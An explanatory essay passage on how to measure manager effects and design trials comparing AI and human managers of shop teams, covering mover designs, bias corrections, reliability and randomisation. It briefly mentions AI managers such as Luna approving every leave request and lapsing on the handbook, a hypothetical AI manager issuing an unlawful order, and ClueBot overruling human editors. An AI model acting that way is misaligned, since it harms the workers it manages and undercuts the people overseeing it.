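where s is the standard deviation of true effects across managers and e is the standard deviation of the noise in one team's result. In a laboratory experiment, Weidmann and colleagues estimated s at 0.22 standard deviations of team performance. With e set to 1 and four teams per manager, the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 0.55, two and a half times the true spread.

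Mover designs suffer from a form of this problem called limited mobility bias. Suppose a company's shops form two groups, and only one manager has ever moved from the first group to the second. If luck raises the new shop's results by 3 points while that manager is there, the regression overestimates the shop's effect by 3, because it assumes the manager's own effect hasn't changed. Other managers' moves link the shops within the second group, so the regression also overestimates the rest of those shops by 3 and underestimates all the group's other managers by 3. Errors like this exaggerate the variation among shops and among managers. They also bias the estimated correlation between manager and shop effects downwards, so good managers seem to work in bad shops more often than they do.

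A bigger company doesn't necessarily have less of this bias, because it has more manager and shop effects to estimate as well as more moves. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) recommends deleting some of the moves at random and rerunning the regression. If the estimates change as moves are removed, the full data probably contain too few moves as well. In German data on workers and employers, the estimated correlation between worker and firm effects was low or negative in samples with few movers per workplace, and clearly positive in samples with many.

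Limited mobility bias should be mild for AI managers if each version has run many of the same shops as the others. It becomes a problem again if a chain runs one version in the East and another in the West, and only one shop has ever switched between them.

### The leave-out correction

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, devised a way to remove this bias. To illustrate the idea, suppose each manager has two teams, all managers are equally good, and each team's result is +1 or −1 by coin toss. A manager's average is then +1, 0, 0 or −1, with equal probability. Squaring these averages to measure how much managers differ gives 0.5 on average, although the true answer is zero. If the evaluator instead multiplies the first team's result by the second's, the four equally likely products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which average zero. The luck cancels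 because one team's luck is unrelated to the other's. A real manager effect would be present in both results, so it would remain in the average product.

In a full regression, the method predicts each outcome from a regression that leaves that outcome out:

noise variance of outcome i = outcome i × (outcome i − prediction made without i)

corrected variance = uncorrected variance − sum over i of (weight of i × noise variance of i)

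The weight depends on how strongly the noise in that outcome affects the variance being estimated. A small shop's takings may fluctuate much more than a large one's, but an older correction assumed that every observation was equally noisy.

In wage data from the Italian region of Veneto, the uncorrected method attributed about 20% of the variance to differences between firms. The older correction reduced this to 16%, and the leave-out method to 13%. The correlation between worker and firm effects was very small under the older correction but 0.28 under the leave-out method. Noise can also make firm effects look less consistent across groups of workers than they are. Firm effects estimated separately from younger and older workers had a correlation of 0.54 before correction and nearly 0.9 after it.

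The method works only if every firm stays connected when any one mover is left out. In Veneto this meant dropping about half the firms. Estimates can also still be imprecise after the bias is removed. Metcalfe and colleagues used a different correction for the same bias in their study of shop managers, and their estimates of the managers' share of the variance in productivity still ranged from 5% to 149% across eight connected sets.

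### The dispute over chief executives

Overfitting is also central to a long-running debate about the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance that researchers attribute to chief executives. Like Bertrand and Schoar, these researchers usually add the terms for individual executives last and credit the executives with whatever additional variation those terms explain.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that the last step also counts luck as part of the executives' effect. According to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Fitza found a CEO effect of 17.7% in real data and still found 13.3% after replacing every return with a random number. Subtracting 13.8%, the upper end of the range for random data, left a CEO effect of 3.9%.

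An effect this large is to be expected in random data. Each extra term in a regression explains, by chance, an average of 1/n of the variance, where n is the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin's replication had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the executives added about 2,228 terms to a regression with 20,348 observations. Noise alone should therefore produce a CEO effect of 10.9%, and they found 11.0%.

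But Fitza's subtraction removes too much, because random returns are all noise, while noise makes up only about 54% of the variance in the replication's real data. Chance should therefore account for about 6 points of the 18.0% CEO effect in those data, leaving about 12. Quigley and Graffin got a similar 13.0% from adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates the spread of the executives' effects instead of fitting each one freely. With that model, the CEO effect was about 22% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

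*How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) replied that the effect is still mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies. The objection is serious because luck can last for years, which neither adjusted R² nor an ordinary multilevel model accounts for.

Researchers still disagree about the size of the CEO effect. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) introduced a technique that gives a much larger effect than the usual methods, and *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) broadly confirmed this in a bigger sample. But *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (2025) tested close to 100 models on data they had not been fitted to, and found that knowing who the chief executive was barely improved predictions. *Contextualized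 CEO Effect* found that adding text about executives and their companies raised the share of variation predicted in new data by 3.54 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the information about the company.

An owner choosing a manager wants to know how the manager will do next year, so tests on new data are the most relevant. The case for large, measurable differences between chief executives looks weak on those tests.

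### Reshuffling who was in charge

Berry and Fowler's method deals with lasting luck as well as overfitting. It leaves the outcomes alone and changes who was in charge when.

1. Fit the outcomes with a separate term for each leader and record r², the share of variation that these terms explain.
2. Within each city, company or team, put the leaders in a random order, keeping each leader's time in office as one block of the original length.
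3. Fit the outcomes again with the shuffled leaders and record the new r².
4. Repeat many times and count how often the shuffled r² is higher than the real one.

Overfitting and slow drift raise the real and shuffled figures by the same amount, on average. A true leader effect raises the real figure more, because the shuffled terms span dates when leadership actually changed.

| Leaders and outcome | Real r² | Average shuffled r² | Share of shuffles that beat the real r² |
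|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.3% |
| US mayors, employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 43% |
| US chief executives, return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 41% |
| NFL coaches, games won | 0.350 | 0.318 | 1.5% |
| Professional basketball coaches, games won | 0.415 | 0.315 | Under 0.1% |

Mayors are the clearest example of how chance can look like a leader effect. A model with a separate variable for each mayor seems to explain 61% of the variation in employment, but it explains just as much when the mayors are put in random order. For national leaders, the gap between the actual and random orders is small but real, and Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. For sports coaches, the share is mostly between 20% and 30%.

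For chief executives, the test found a significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, how much cash companies held. The effect on selling and administrative costs fell just short of significance. Real chief executives explained 57% of the variation in those costs, compared with 25% for shuffled ones, but 6% of shuffles explained more than the real order did. The test can also miss small effects. In simulations, it usually failed to detect leader effects that made up 5% of the variation, but in most settings it reliably detected those that made up 15%.

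A null result doesn't show that leaders are useless. Like a mover design, the test compares leaders only with one another. If boards always appoint equally able people, it will find no difference between leaders, even if a replacement picked at random would ruin the company.

The test can also raise a false alarm if owners replace leaders after bad results. In the NFL, winning one standard deviation more games lowers a coach's chance of replacement by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. Berry and Fowler simulated this behaviour in every setting they studied, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 8.5%, compared with the intended 5%. Owners of AI managers may react more strongly to bad results, because they can replace a model quickly and without paying severance.

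The test also needs enough changes of leader. If three models have run Andon Market in succession, there are only six possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than one in six, or 17%, even if the real order fits best. A chain that upgrades all its shops on the same day has the same problem, because the shops all switch versions at the same time. Staggered upgrades give the evaluator many more orders to compare.

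### How reliable is one manager's score?

Evidence that managers differ doesn't show which of them are good. For that, an evaluator needs the reliability of their scores, the share of the variation in estimated effects that reflects real differences:

r = s² / (s² + e²/k)

With s = 0.22, e = 1 and four teams per manager, the share of variation in the scores that comes from true effects is 0.0484 / (0.0484 + 0.25), or about 0.16. The remaining 84%, roughly, is noise. The last column of this table assumes that true effects and noise are both normally distributed.

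| Teams per manager | Reliability | Chance that the higher-scoring of two managers is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 63% |
| 21 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 83 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 186 | 0.90 | 90% |

An evaluator can reduce e as well as increase k. Measuring the workers' ability beforehand, for example, removes some of the variation that would otherwise count as noise. If this halved e, 21 teams would be enough for a reliability of 0.8.

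Reliability also shows how far to trust a score. Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average of all managers, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable:

best guess = average + r × (score − average)

If one manager scores 0.50 above the mean over four teams and another scores 0.20 above it over 83, the best guesses of their true effects are 0.08 and 0.16, so the second manager ranks higher. The correction for luck is largest for the top scorer. Among 50 managers with four teams each, the top scorer will, on average, score 1.23 above the mean but have a true effect of about 0.20.

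Metcalfe and colleagues shrank their managers' scores in this way, using a method called Empirical Bayes that estimates s and e from the data. Mixed-effects models build shrinkage into the regression. According to *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023), this avoids limited mobility bias but pulls every effect towards the overall mean. A brilliant or terrible manager with few teams will therefore look ordinary. Shrinkage usually works well for an owner ranking hundreds of managers, but less well for one who needs to catch a single harmful manager early.

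### Comparing two managers

A company choosing between two AI managers needs more data than the table suggests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level, it needs this many independent teams under each manager:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × e² / d²

With e = 1 and d = 0.22, each manager would need about 324 teams. With only 83 teams each, the company would detect the difference about 29% of the time. A reliability of 0.8 is good enough for sorting a large group of managers, many of whom differ by more than 0.22, but not for deciding which of two similar managers is better.

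An AI manager can run 324 teams at once, but this removes most of the noise only if the teams' luck is independent.

### When hundreds of teams share their luck

Teams under copies of one AI manager often share some of their luck. An outage at the provider, a faulty update to a shared tool or a supplier's price rise can affect all of them in the same week. If the noise in any two teams' outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n teams carry only as much information as this smaller number of independent ones:

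effective number of teams = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Even a small correlation of 0.05 reduces 100 teams to an effective number of 100 / 5.95, or about 17. Adding teams soon stops helping, because the effective number of teams can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 20. With a million teams, the reliability of the manager's score would still be just under 0.5.

If the two managers run similar teams in the same weeks, some luck cancels out, such as the rise in takings at Christmas. An outage at only one manager's provider can still distort the comparison. Frequent outages are a fault of the system and should count against it, but one outage in a month-long trial is little evidence of how often they happen.

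Evaluators also have to distinguish shared luck from shared habits. If hundreds of copies of an agent approve every request for leave, as Luna and Mona did, their teams' results will resemble one another because of the manager effect, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. A single week of data can't separate this habit from a bad week, but repeating the trial in other weeks can, because only the habit persists. If shared luck is independent from one week to the next, testing 100 new teams a week for 20 weeks would be equivalent to testing 324 independent teams.

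The leave-out method needs a similar adjustment. Luck that affects a worker's wages at a firm in one year can also affect them in other years, so Kline and colleagues got a lower and more credible figure for the variation between firms when they left out all of a worker's years at a firm together. An evaluator of AI managers could likewise leave out all the results from the same week together. Ignoring such dependence can make estimates look much more precise than they are. When Kline and colleagues related firm effects to workers' ages and firm size, standard errors calculated as if the estimated effects were independent were too small by a factor of at least two, and in one case by a factor of about 24.

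### Many copies, one manager

Suppose a study compares 300 shops run by 300 different human managers with 300 shops run by copies of one AI system. The study would sample 300 human managers but only one AI manager. If AI systems differ from one another as much as the managers in the laboratory did, the standard error for AI managers in general can't fall below 0.22, no matter how many shops that one system runs. To estimate the average AI manager's effect to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the study would need at least 19 different systems. It would probably need more, because models from the same developer are likely to share strengths and faults.

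It is also unclear how much AI managers differ. Even if an evaluator could measure the effects of six AI systems without noise, the 95% confidence interval for s would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the standard deviation of those six effects. Reliability and shrinkage both depend on s, so any calculation that borrows 0.22 from human managers is provisional.

An owner deciding whether to install one particular system doesn't need to know how AI managers perform in general, and results from 300 shops using that system may be enough. But if the provider replaces the model, those results are for the old version. How well they predict the new version's performance depends on how much versions differ, and the owner can't estimate that from shops that all used the same version.

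## What does assigning managers to human teams at random show?

When managers are assigned to teams at random, a manager can't earn a good record by getting the easy teams, and an evaluator doesn't have to guess why anyone moved. But companies almost never assign managers this way, so the clearest evidence about human managers comes from a laboratory.

### Four teams per manager

The figure of 0.22 for the spread of managers' true effects comes from an experiment that Weidmann and colleagues ran at the University of Essex. The 555 participants had an average age of 25, and 186 of them served as managers while the rest were workers. Each manager led four teams in turn, each time with two randomly chosen workers.

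Before the team rounds, everyone worked alone on three four-minute tests of numerical, spatial and analytical reasoning. The team task had three modules covering the same three kinds of problem. The manager decided who worked on which module, could move people at any moment, and solved problems too. A team's score was the score of its weakest module, so a team with 20, 18 and 6 points scored 6.

The manager's screen showed the team's score but not which module was limiting it. Each worker could see the score of the module they were working on, so the manager had to keep asking them. Workers received a fixed fee, so managers couldn't motivate them with money. The managers' own pay depended partly on the team's result. Each team spent about 15 minutes together, including eight minutes on the problems.

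### From residuals to 0.22

A team may do well simply because its members are quick at puzzles. To allow for this, Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from the tests its members had taken alone:

team score = a × manager's test score + b × workers' average test score + residual

The residual is the part of the score that the members' own skill doesn't predict. Suppose the tests predict that a team will score 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, and it scores 0.7 above. Its residual is +0.4. If the same manager's other three teams have residuals of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.5, the manager's estimated contribution is the average of the four, 0.2.

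Four teams are too few to say much about any one manager, so the experiment's main result is the spread of contributions across all managers. As in the coin-toss example, multiplying the residuals of two teams under the same manager cancels independent luck on average, so the average product estimates the variance of the true contributions. That average was about 0.05, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.22. The pre-registered test, based on what random assignment alone would produce, gave a p-value of 0.03. Contributions estimated from three rounds also predicted the results of the fourth.

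Without the adjustment for puzzle-solving skill, the manager effect rises to 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 gain from raising both workers' average test score by one standard deviation. An earlier version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, put a good manager's impact at roughly twice a good worker's. The two comparisons may be compatible, because each team has one manager and two workers.

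The estimate of 0.22 is uncertain for two reasons. Among the 90 managers chosen by lottery, one estimate fell to 0.18 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.19), although a sample half the size would often produce that result even if the effect were real. Each manager's four teams also came from the same two-hour session of 12 to 18 people. If one session happened to have unusually cooperative workers, every manager in it would have benefited in all four rounds, and the estimate of the managers' effect would include that benefit.

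An evaluator would have to change this task to test an AI manager. A current model would solve the numerical problems far faster than any student, so the team's score would largely measure the model's own problem-solving. Subtracting a × the AI's test score wouldn't fix this, because a was estimated from people with much lower scores, and the linear relationship may not hold at the AI's level. It would be simpler to stop both AI and human managers from solving problems themselves.

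### Managers who wanted the job

Before the team rounds, all participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be a manager. In 20 of the 39 sessions, the people who wanted the job most got it. In the other 19, managers were chosen by lottery.

Teams under self-promoted managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams under lottery managers, or about 0.10 lower after adjustments for skill and other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted difference is about −0.27 to +0.02. This is probably too narrow, because the experiment randomly assigned whole sessions to one selection rule or the other, while the standard errors treat the 728 teams as separately assigned. The evidence that wanting the job was no advantage is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

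Overconfidence may be part of the explanation. People who wanted to be in charge overrated their own performance more than others did, and the self-promoted managers who thought most highly of their people skills tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

This finding suggests that if a trial uses volunteers as its human managers, the AI may be compared with slightly worse managers than if the company had picked them at random from its staff.

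### What the better managers did

Better managers monitored the weakest module more closely. In about 13% of teams, someone was still working on a module at least ten points ahead of the weakest one when time ran out. For managers one standard deviation better than average, the figure was about 7%. Good managers also matched people to modules well at the start. Teams whose managers always began with the best match scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than teams whose managers never did. Individual workers also solved problems faster under some managers than others, which Weidmann and colleagues attribute to motivation.

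Together these three measures account for 29% of the variation in managers' estimated contributions. Some of that comes from how the measures are calculated, since a worker who happens to have a fast round raises both the team's score and the manager's motivation measure.

Monitoring and allocation in this task are close to bookkeeping. There are only six ways to give three people one module each, and a short program could pick the best assignment and prompt the workers for their module scores every minute. An AI manager could therefore do very well here and still be poor at handling a resentful employee.

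### Promotions and shop sales

Weidmann and colleagues checked whether managers' scores in the experiment were related to their careers outside the laboratory, using LinkedIn job histories for 73 of them. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher received 0.16 more promotions a year, which is a large difference given the average of 0.25. But a promotion reflects an employer's opinion of a manager, not the results of a team they ran. The researchers also counted some moves from low-wage to high-wage countries as promotions, even when the role was similar.

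The second check used a South American retailer with 500 grocery stores. Its managers took tests of the same broad skills instead of doing the team task, and the researchers compared their scores with their effects on store sales, estimated with a mover design. In the laboratory, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and a game about assigning workers to tasks had predicted success among lottery managers about equally well. Only the game predicted success in the stores. In a sample of 94 managers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the game had effects on sales that were 0.19 standard deviations better.

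The study also reports that sales rise by 25% when a store gets a manager one standard deviation better than average. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same sales records to estimate how good each manager was and to measure the rise. A few lucky months could therefore both make a manager look good and show up as a jump in sales when that manager arrived.

### What 15 minutes leave out

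As its authors acknowledge, the experiment doesn't cover skills that matter in long relationships, such as resolving conflicts. It also leaves out hiring, training and dismissal, and managers don't have to deal with workers quitting or arriving late. The score appears as soon as time runs out, and everyone agrees on what it measures.

These omissions would probably favour an AI manager. Luna's worst lapse developed over 23 shifts, and a model could easily keep the handbook Luna forgot in working memory for a quarter of an hour. A theoretical paper, *AI v.s. Humans as Managers* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2026), points to another possible weakness. In its model, the effort a job takes rises and falls over time, and only the worker observes this directly. Human managers can pick up on the change and adapt their supervision, while AI managers can respond only to public information. That assumption may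 be wrong for an AI manager that talks to its staff every day, but an eight-minute task could hardly test it, because a worker's circumstances barely change in that time.

### The same leaders with human and AI teams

Laboratory trials with people are expensive and hard to schedule. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether AI agents could stand in for the workers under human leaders. Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first, and the others led the AI teams first.

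The teams solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a broken machine. Each member held some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues and then divide 100 points among five possible answers, according to how likely each seemed.

In *Leadership Skills*, a 2025 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leader one standard deviation better than average raised performance by a similar amount with AI teams (about 0.67 standard deviations) and human teams (about 0.61). Both effects are much larger than the 0.28 in the Essex experiment, probably because leaders in this study collected all the information and gave the final answer alone.

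The same people also tended to do well in both settings. The correlation between leaders' average scores with human and AI teams was 0.67. Noise in both scores lowers that figure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability with humans × reliability with AI)

After correcting for noise, the estimated true correlation is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.88. The correlation was 0.69 after the researchers removed the part of performance due to puzzle-solving, typing speed and fluid intelligence. The AI version cost $23 per participant, and the human version cost $114.

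Emotion seemed to matter less with AI followers. Leaders who used more positive language had better results with human teams, but the link was about half as strong with AI teams and not clearly different from zero. Some leaders also said strong human followers were better to work with, because they filtered the information and occasionally suggested a better way to solve the puzzle.

### Would simulated staff predict how an AI manager treats people?

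The experiment gives only weak support for testing AI managers on simulated staff before giving them real ones, because all of its leaders were human. The correlation of 0.81 shows that the ways in which people differ as leaders matter similarly for both kinds of team, but AI managers may differ from one another in other ways.

For instance, suppose one AI manager sends each follower 30 questions at once. AI followers answer them all within seconds, so this manager gets every clue and wins. Human followers skim the list, answer three questions and start to ignore the messages. The human leaders in the experiment had to type their questions under a time limit, so they could hardly have sent that many. An AI manager might also understand followers that run on its own model unusually well, an advantage it would lose with people.

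A correlation also shows only how managers rank against each other. Even if tests with simulated staff ranked ten AI managers correctly, all ten could still be worse than an ordinary human manager at leading human staff. The simulated followers in this experiment were also not designed to reproduce the variety of human behaviour. They did not miss shifts, ask for days off or resign, so leaders had no chance to be too lenient or too harsh.

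To validate the reverse step, an evaluator would have to give the same AI managers both simulated and human teams and compare the results. This would take many AI managers, because with only six, an observed correlation of 0.81 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98.

Until someone does this, simulated staff are most useful for ruling systems out. A developer has good reason to keep an AI manager away from real employees if it gives a simulated one an unlawful order, but a system that behaves well in simulation still needs a small, closely watched trial with people.

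### An AI manager, a human manager, or both

The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes a trial at Student Marketing Agency, a Vancouver company whose student employees work remotely with flexible hours. The developer Inspira ran the trial with academics from three American universities. It involved a senior manager and 26 of the agency's 83 employees, and compared one group coached by a human manager, one by Inspira's AI manager and one by both.

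| Outcome | Human manager | AI manager | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned the workday in advance | 45% | 44% | 72% |
| Logged in on time | 44% | 42% | 46% |

These outcomes measure planning and punctuality, not output, so an employee could do well on them and still do poor work. The BBC doesn't say whether employees were assigned to the groups at random, and the company that sells the AI manager helped run the comparison.

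The groups had about nine people each. If individual employees' planning rates vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 30 points. The near-tie between the AI and human managers would then be compatible with a big advantage for either, and even the 27-point gain from using both could be due to chance.

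If that gain is real, it may still have little to do with AI. Employees with two managers probably get more reminders than employees with one. A fourth group with a human manager and an ordinary calendar alert would have shown whether the AI added anything beyond reminders.

*Is There Management Potential for AI?*, by Grensing-Pophal, reports different results from an Inspira study with 27 employees of a digital marketing firm. The AI-managed group planned its workdays 74% of the time, and the human-managed group 60%. These figures may come from another phase of the same trial or another way of counting, but the discrepancy between the reports is a further reason not to rely on either set.

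### Newer trials

Larger experiments exist, but most of them vary something narrower than who manages a team. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), an AI manager supposedly picked the best player on a team for a bonus, but the choice was random, as the researchers revealed afterwards. Because the awards were random, they couldn't be wiser or fairer under one manager label than under another. This makes the design good for studying how people react to an AI manager, but it can't show whether an AI manages well.

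*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* is closer to actual management, since its 382 participants did repeated production tasks under human, AI or hybrid managers in a workplace built in Minecraft. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* recommends using online marketplaces for small paid jobs as model workplaces, where people can work under actual AI management in different configurations. Researchers can assign managers at random in these marketplaces and measure output within hours. But people hired for an hour don't have careers to protect or colleagues to swap shifts with.

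Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* reports a randomised field experiment with gig workers, who take individual jobs through a platform. A "collaborative" form of algorithmic control raised both their earnings and their job satisfaction. This setting is closer to a real workplace, although the platform manages individual workers rather than a team.

Alibaba's experiment shows how quickly a large company can run a trial. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the company used employee numbers to split 647 customer service workers at random into a group with an AI agent and a group without one. They handled 680,676 chats in 17 days. The workers supervised the AI, which is the reverse of having an AI manager. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after the experiment ended, so no comparison group remained for measuring effects on turnover or skills.

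More evidence may come from *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation* (Abel, 2026), a registered experiment on whether people lose interest in their work when an AI evaluates it instead of a person. But none of these trials randomly assigned AI managers to whole teams at real workplaces and then followed the results for months.

### Randomise whole sites

Suppose a chain of shops wants to run such a trial, and each shop has two sales teams. The chain could give one team in every shop an AI manager and leave the other with a human manager, so that both teams have the same location, customers and season.

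But the teams may affect each other. In this invented example, a human-managed team normally makes 100 sales a week. An AI manager raises its team's sales by 6, but 4 of those come from customers the other team would have served.

| Managers in the shop | Sales of an AI-managed team | Sales of a human-managed team |
|---|---|---|
| Both human | – | 100 |
| One of each | 106 | 96 |
| Both AI | 102 | – |

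A trial inside the shops compares 106 with 96 and shows a gain of 10, but if the chain then installs AI managers everywhere, it gains only 2 per team. The trial overstates the gain because of interference, in which one team's manager affects the outcomes of other teams. Interference can also hide a real benefit, for example if human managers copy a good rota from the AI.

Randomising whole shops solves the problem by comparing 102 with 100. The chain can also measure the interference directly by including some mixed shops, where the human-managed teams sell 96 instead of 100. Two teams in one shop are affected by many of the same chance events, so a trial that randomises whole shops needs more teams. The chain can recover some precision by pairing shops with similar past sales and tossing a coin within each pair.

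Separate sites can also interfere with each other. Shops in the same street compete for customers, and staff in different branches talk to each other about their managers. If all copies of an AI manager write to a shared memory, a lesson from one shop also changes how the AI behaves in the next. The chain should give each site its own memory during the trial, unless it plans to share memory after the rollout. With shared memory, the AI-managed shops behave partly like one large site.

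### Alternate the managers

Another option is to switch each shop between an AI and a human manager at random intervals. Permanent differences between shops then cancel out of the comparison, as they do in a mover design.

The main danger is carryover. Suppose an AI manager adds 6 to a shop's takings each week it is in charge, and the training it gives staff adds another 3 the following week, whoever is in charge then.

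| Manager this week | Manager last week | Takings above the usual level |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 9 |
| AI | Human | 6 |
| Human | AI | 3 |
| Human | Human | 0 |

A shop that kept the AI would take 9 more a week than one that kept the human. If the managers alternate weekly, each AI week follows a human week and brings in 6, while each human week follows an AI week and brings in 3. The evaluator would then measure a difference of 3, a third of the true difference. If the managers change every two weeks and the evaluator ignores the first week after each change, the evaluator compares 9 with 0. A random order also works, because all four rows of the table then occur and the evaluator can estimate the immediate and delayed effects separately.

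These solutions work only if carryover fades before a block ends. Lazear and colleagues found that a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker remained after a year, so switching managers weekly would give badly wrong estimates of the effects of training. The problem is even worse for hiring, because the next manager inherits the new employee. Alternation is best suited to decisions whose effects fade quickly, such as daily task allocation and reminders.

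Workers can also act in anticipation of a switch. If staff know that an AI as lenient as Luna will be back on Monday, they may save their leave requests until then, leaving the AI's weeks short of staff and making the human's weeks look well run. The chain can reduce this effect by keeping the dates of future switches secret.

A large chain could combine the two designs by putting a third of its shops under AI managers for a full year, keeping a third under human managers, and switching the remaining third between the two at random every month. The switching shops would give an early estimate of the quick effects, while comparing the other two groups would show the effects on turnover and customer loyalty and the results of hiring.

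### Count the people who leave

Staff turnover can bias the comparison even when managers are assigned at random. Imagine two groups of ten workers, one managed by an AI and the other by a human. In each group, five workers produce 80 units a week and five produce 120. The AI has no effect on anyone's output, but three of its slower workers resign. Its seven remaining workers produce 109 on average, compared with 100 in the human-managed group. The AI seems to have raised productivity by 9%, even though its group's total output has fallen from 1,000 to 760.

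The chain should therefore compare all the shops it assigned to each manager, including their vacancies, replacement costs and total output, and report resignations as a separate outcome. Departures can be part of a manager's effect, as they were in the Italian offices that Fenizia studied.

An evaluator can use a method David Lee published in 2009 to put limits on the AI's effect on the workers who stayed. Three of the ten AI-managed workers left, so the evaluator removes three from the human-managed group. Removing the three slowest raises that group's average to 109, which makes the AI's effect zero. Removing the three fastest lowers it to 91, which makes the effect about 17. The true effect lies between these limits, as long as the AI made some people leave and didn't persuade anyone to stay who would have left under a human manager.

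The choice of manager may also affect who applies. Chan and Prometti (2025), in *AI as Manager and Job Preferences*, registered a field experiment in which people weigh job offers that differ in pay, flexibility and type of manager. To distinguish this effect from the effect on existing staff, the chain should fix the list of employees the day before the lottery and analyse later recruits separately.

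### Should workers know their manager is an AI?

People may behave differently when they know their manager is an AI. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 participants a human or an AI partner to create advertisements with. Participants who recognised that their partner was an AI sent more messages about the task and fewer personal ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the AI was a teammate rather than a manager and recognition wasn't randomly assigned.

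Workers may also trust AI managers less than human ones, as Li and Bitterly conclude in *AI Managers May Be Efficient—But Do Workers Trust Them?*. They surveyed 400 food delivery riders in two Chinese cities. Half worked for an algorithm alone, and half also had human managers who could adjust unfair assignments and help riders contest penalties. They also asked 400 American employees to imagine one kind of manager or the other. The survey of riders doesn't isolate the cause, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. In further studies reported in HKUST Business Review, employees strongly preferred a human manager when they wanted emotional support.

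A researcher could separate the effect of the AI's decisions from the effect of the AI label by telling some people that a human's instructions came from an AI, and others that an AI's instructions came from a human. This deception is defensible in a short experiment if participants learn the truth at the end. It is much harder to defend in a real job, where a worker may confide in the manager about an illness or decide whether to stay.

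The chain should tell all staff whether their manager is an AI. Staff will normally know this once AI managers are in regular use, so a secret trial would measure an effect that the owner couldn't reproduce. They also have to know whom to approach when the manager gets something wrong. People who measure outcomes, such as inspectors posing as customers, needn't know which shops have an AI manager.

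Being open about the trial can also distort its results. Workers may be curious or hostile in the first month and indifferent by the fourth, so the trial has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Human managers who know that an AI might replace them may work unusually hard or start looking for another job. The chain can check for this by comparing their shops' results before and during the trial.

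### Appeals change the manager

Workers may not accept an AI manager as it is. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010 and sometimes overruled human editors. After editors objected, its developers changed its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

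This was good for Wikipedia, but in a trial it would make the manager in the last month different from the one in the first. Refusing to change anything would be worse if the AI was treating people unfairly. An evaluator can set up the appeals process before the trial, treat it as part of the system under test, and record the date of every change. If the developers fix a fault, they should update all the AI-managed shops together, and the evaluator should report results from before and after the change.

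The human-managed shops need an equally good appeals process. Otherwise the AI might get credit for benefits that such a process would bring under any manager. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that workers under AI management needed both a way to inspect and contest the AI's patterns and a channel for discussing the work. Staff had also been able to negotiate exceptions with human managers and learn from them. A trial that measures only sales would miss the loss of these opportunities until it affected skills or turnover.

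### Limits on experimenting with workers

A shop worker in a year-long trial has more at stake than the participants in Essex, who risked only a dull afternoon. The worker could lose pay, a reference or a job, and may find it hard to refuse an employer's request to take part. If the lottery assigns whole shops, workers can avoid an AI manager only by leaving their shop. The chain should at least offer them a transfer on the same pay, and someone outside the worker's line of management should handle the request. The analysis should still count workers who transfer as part of the shop where they worked at the time of the lottery.

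A person should make the final decision on dismissals, pay cuts and disciplinary action, and should check that rotas are lawful, as Andon Labs did with Luna's rotas. These reviewers are part of the system under test, so the evaluator should log every decision they blocked and how long they spent reviewing. The trial also needs a rule, written in advance, for stopping early if injuries, resignations or unpaid wages rise above a stated level.

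The EU's AI Act classifies many AI managers as high-risk. The category includes systems intended to make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Employers who use such a system will have to inform workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

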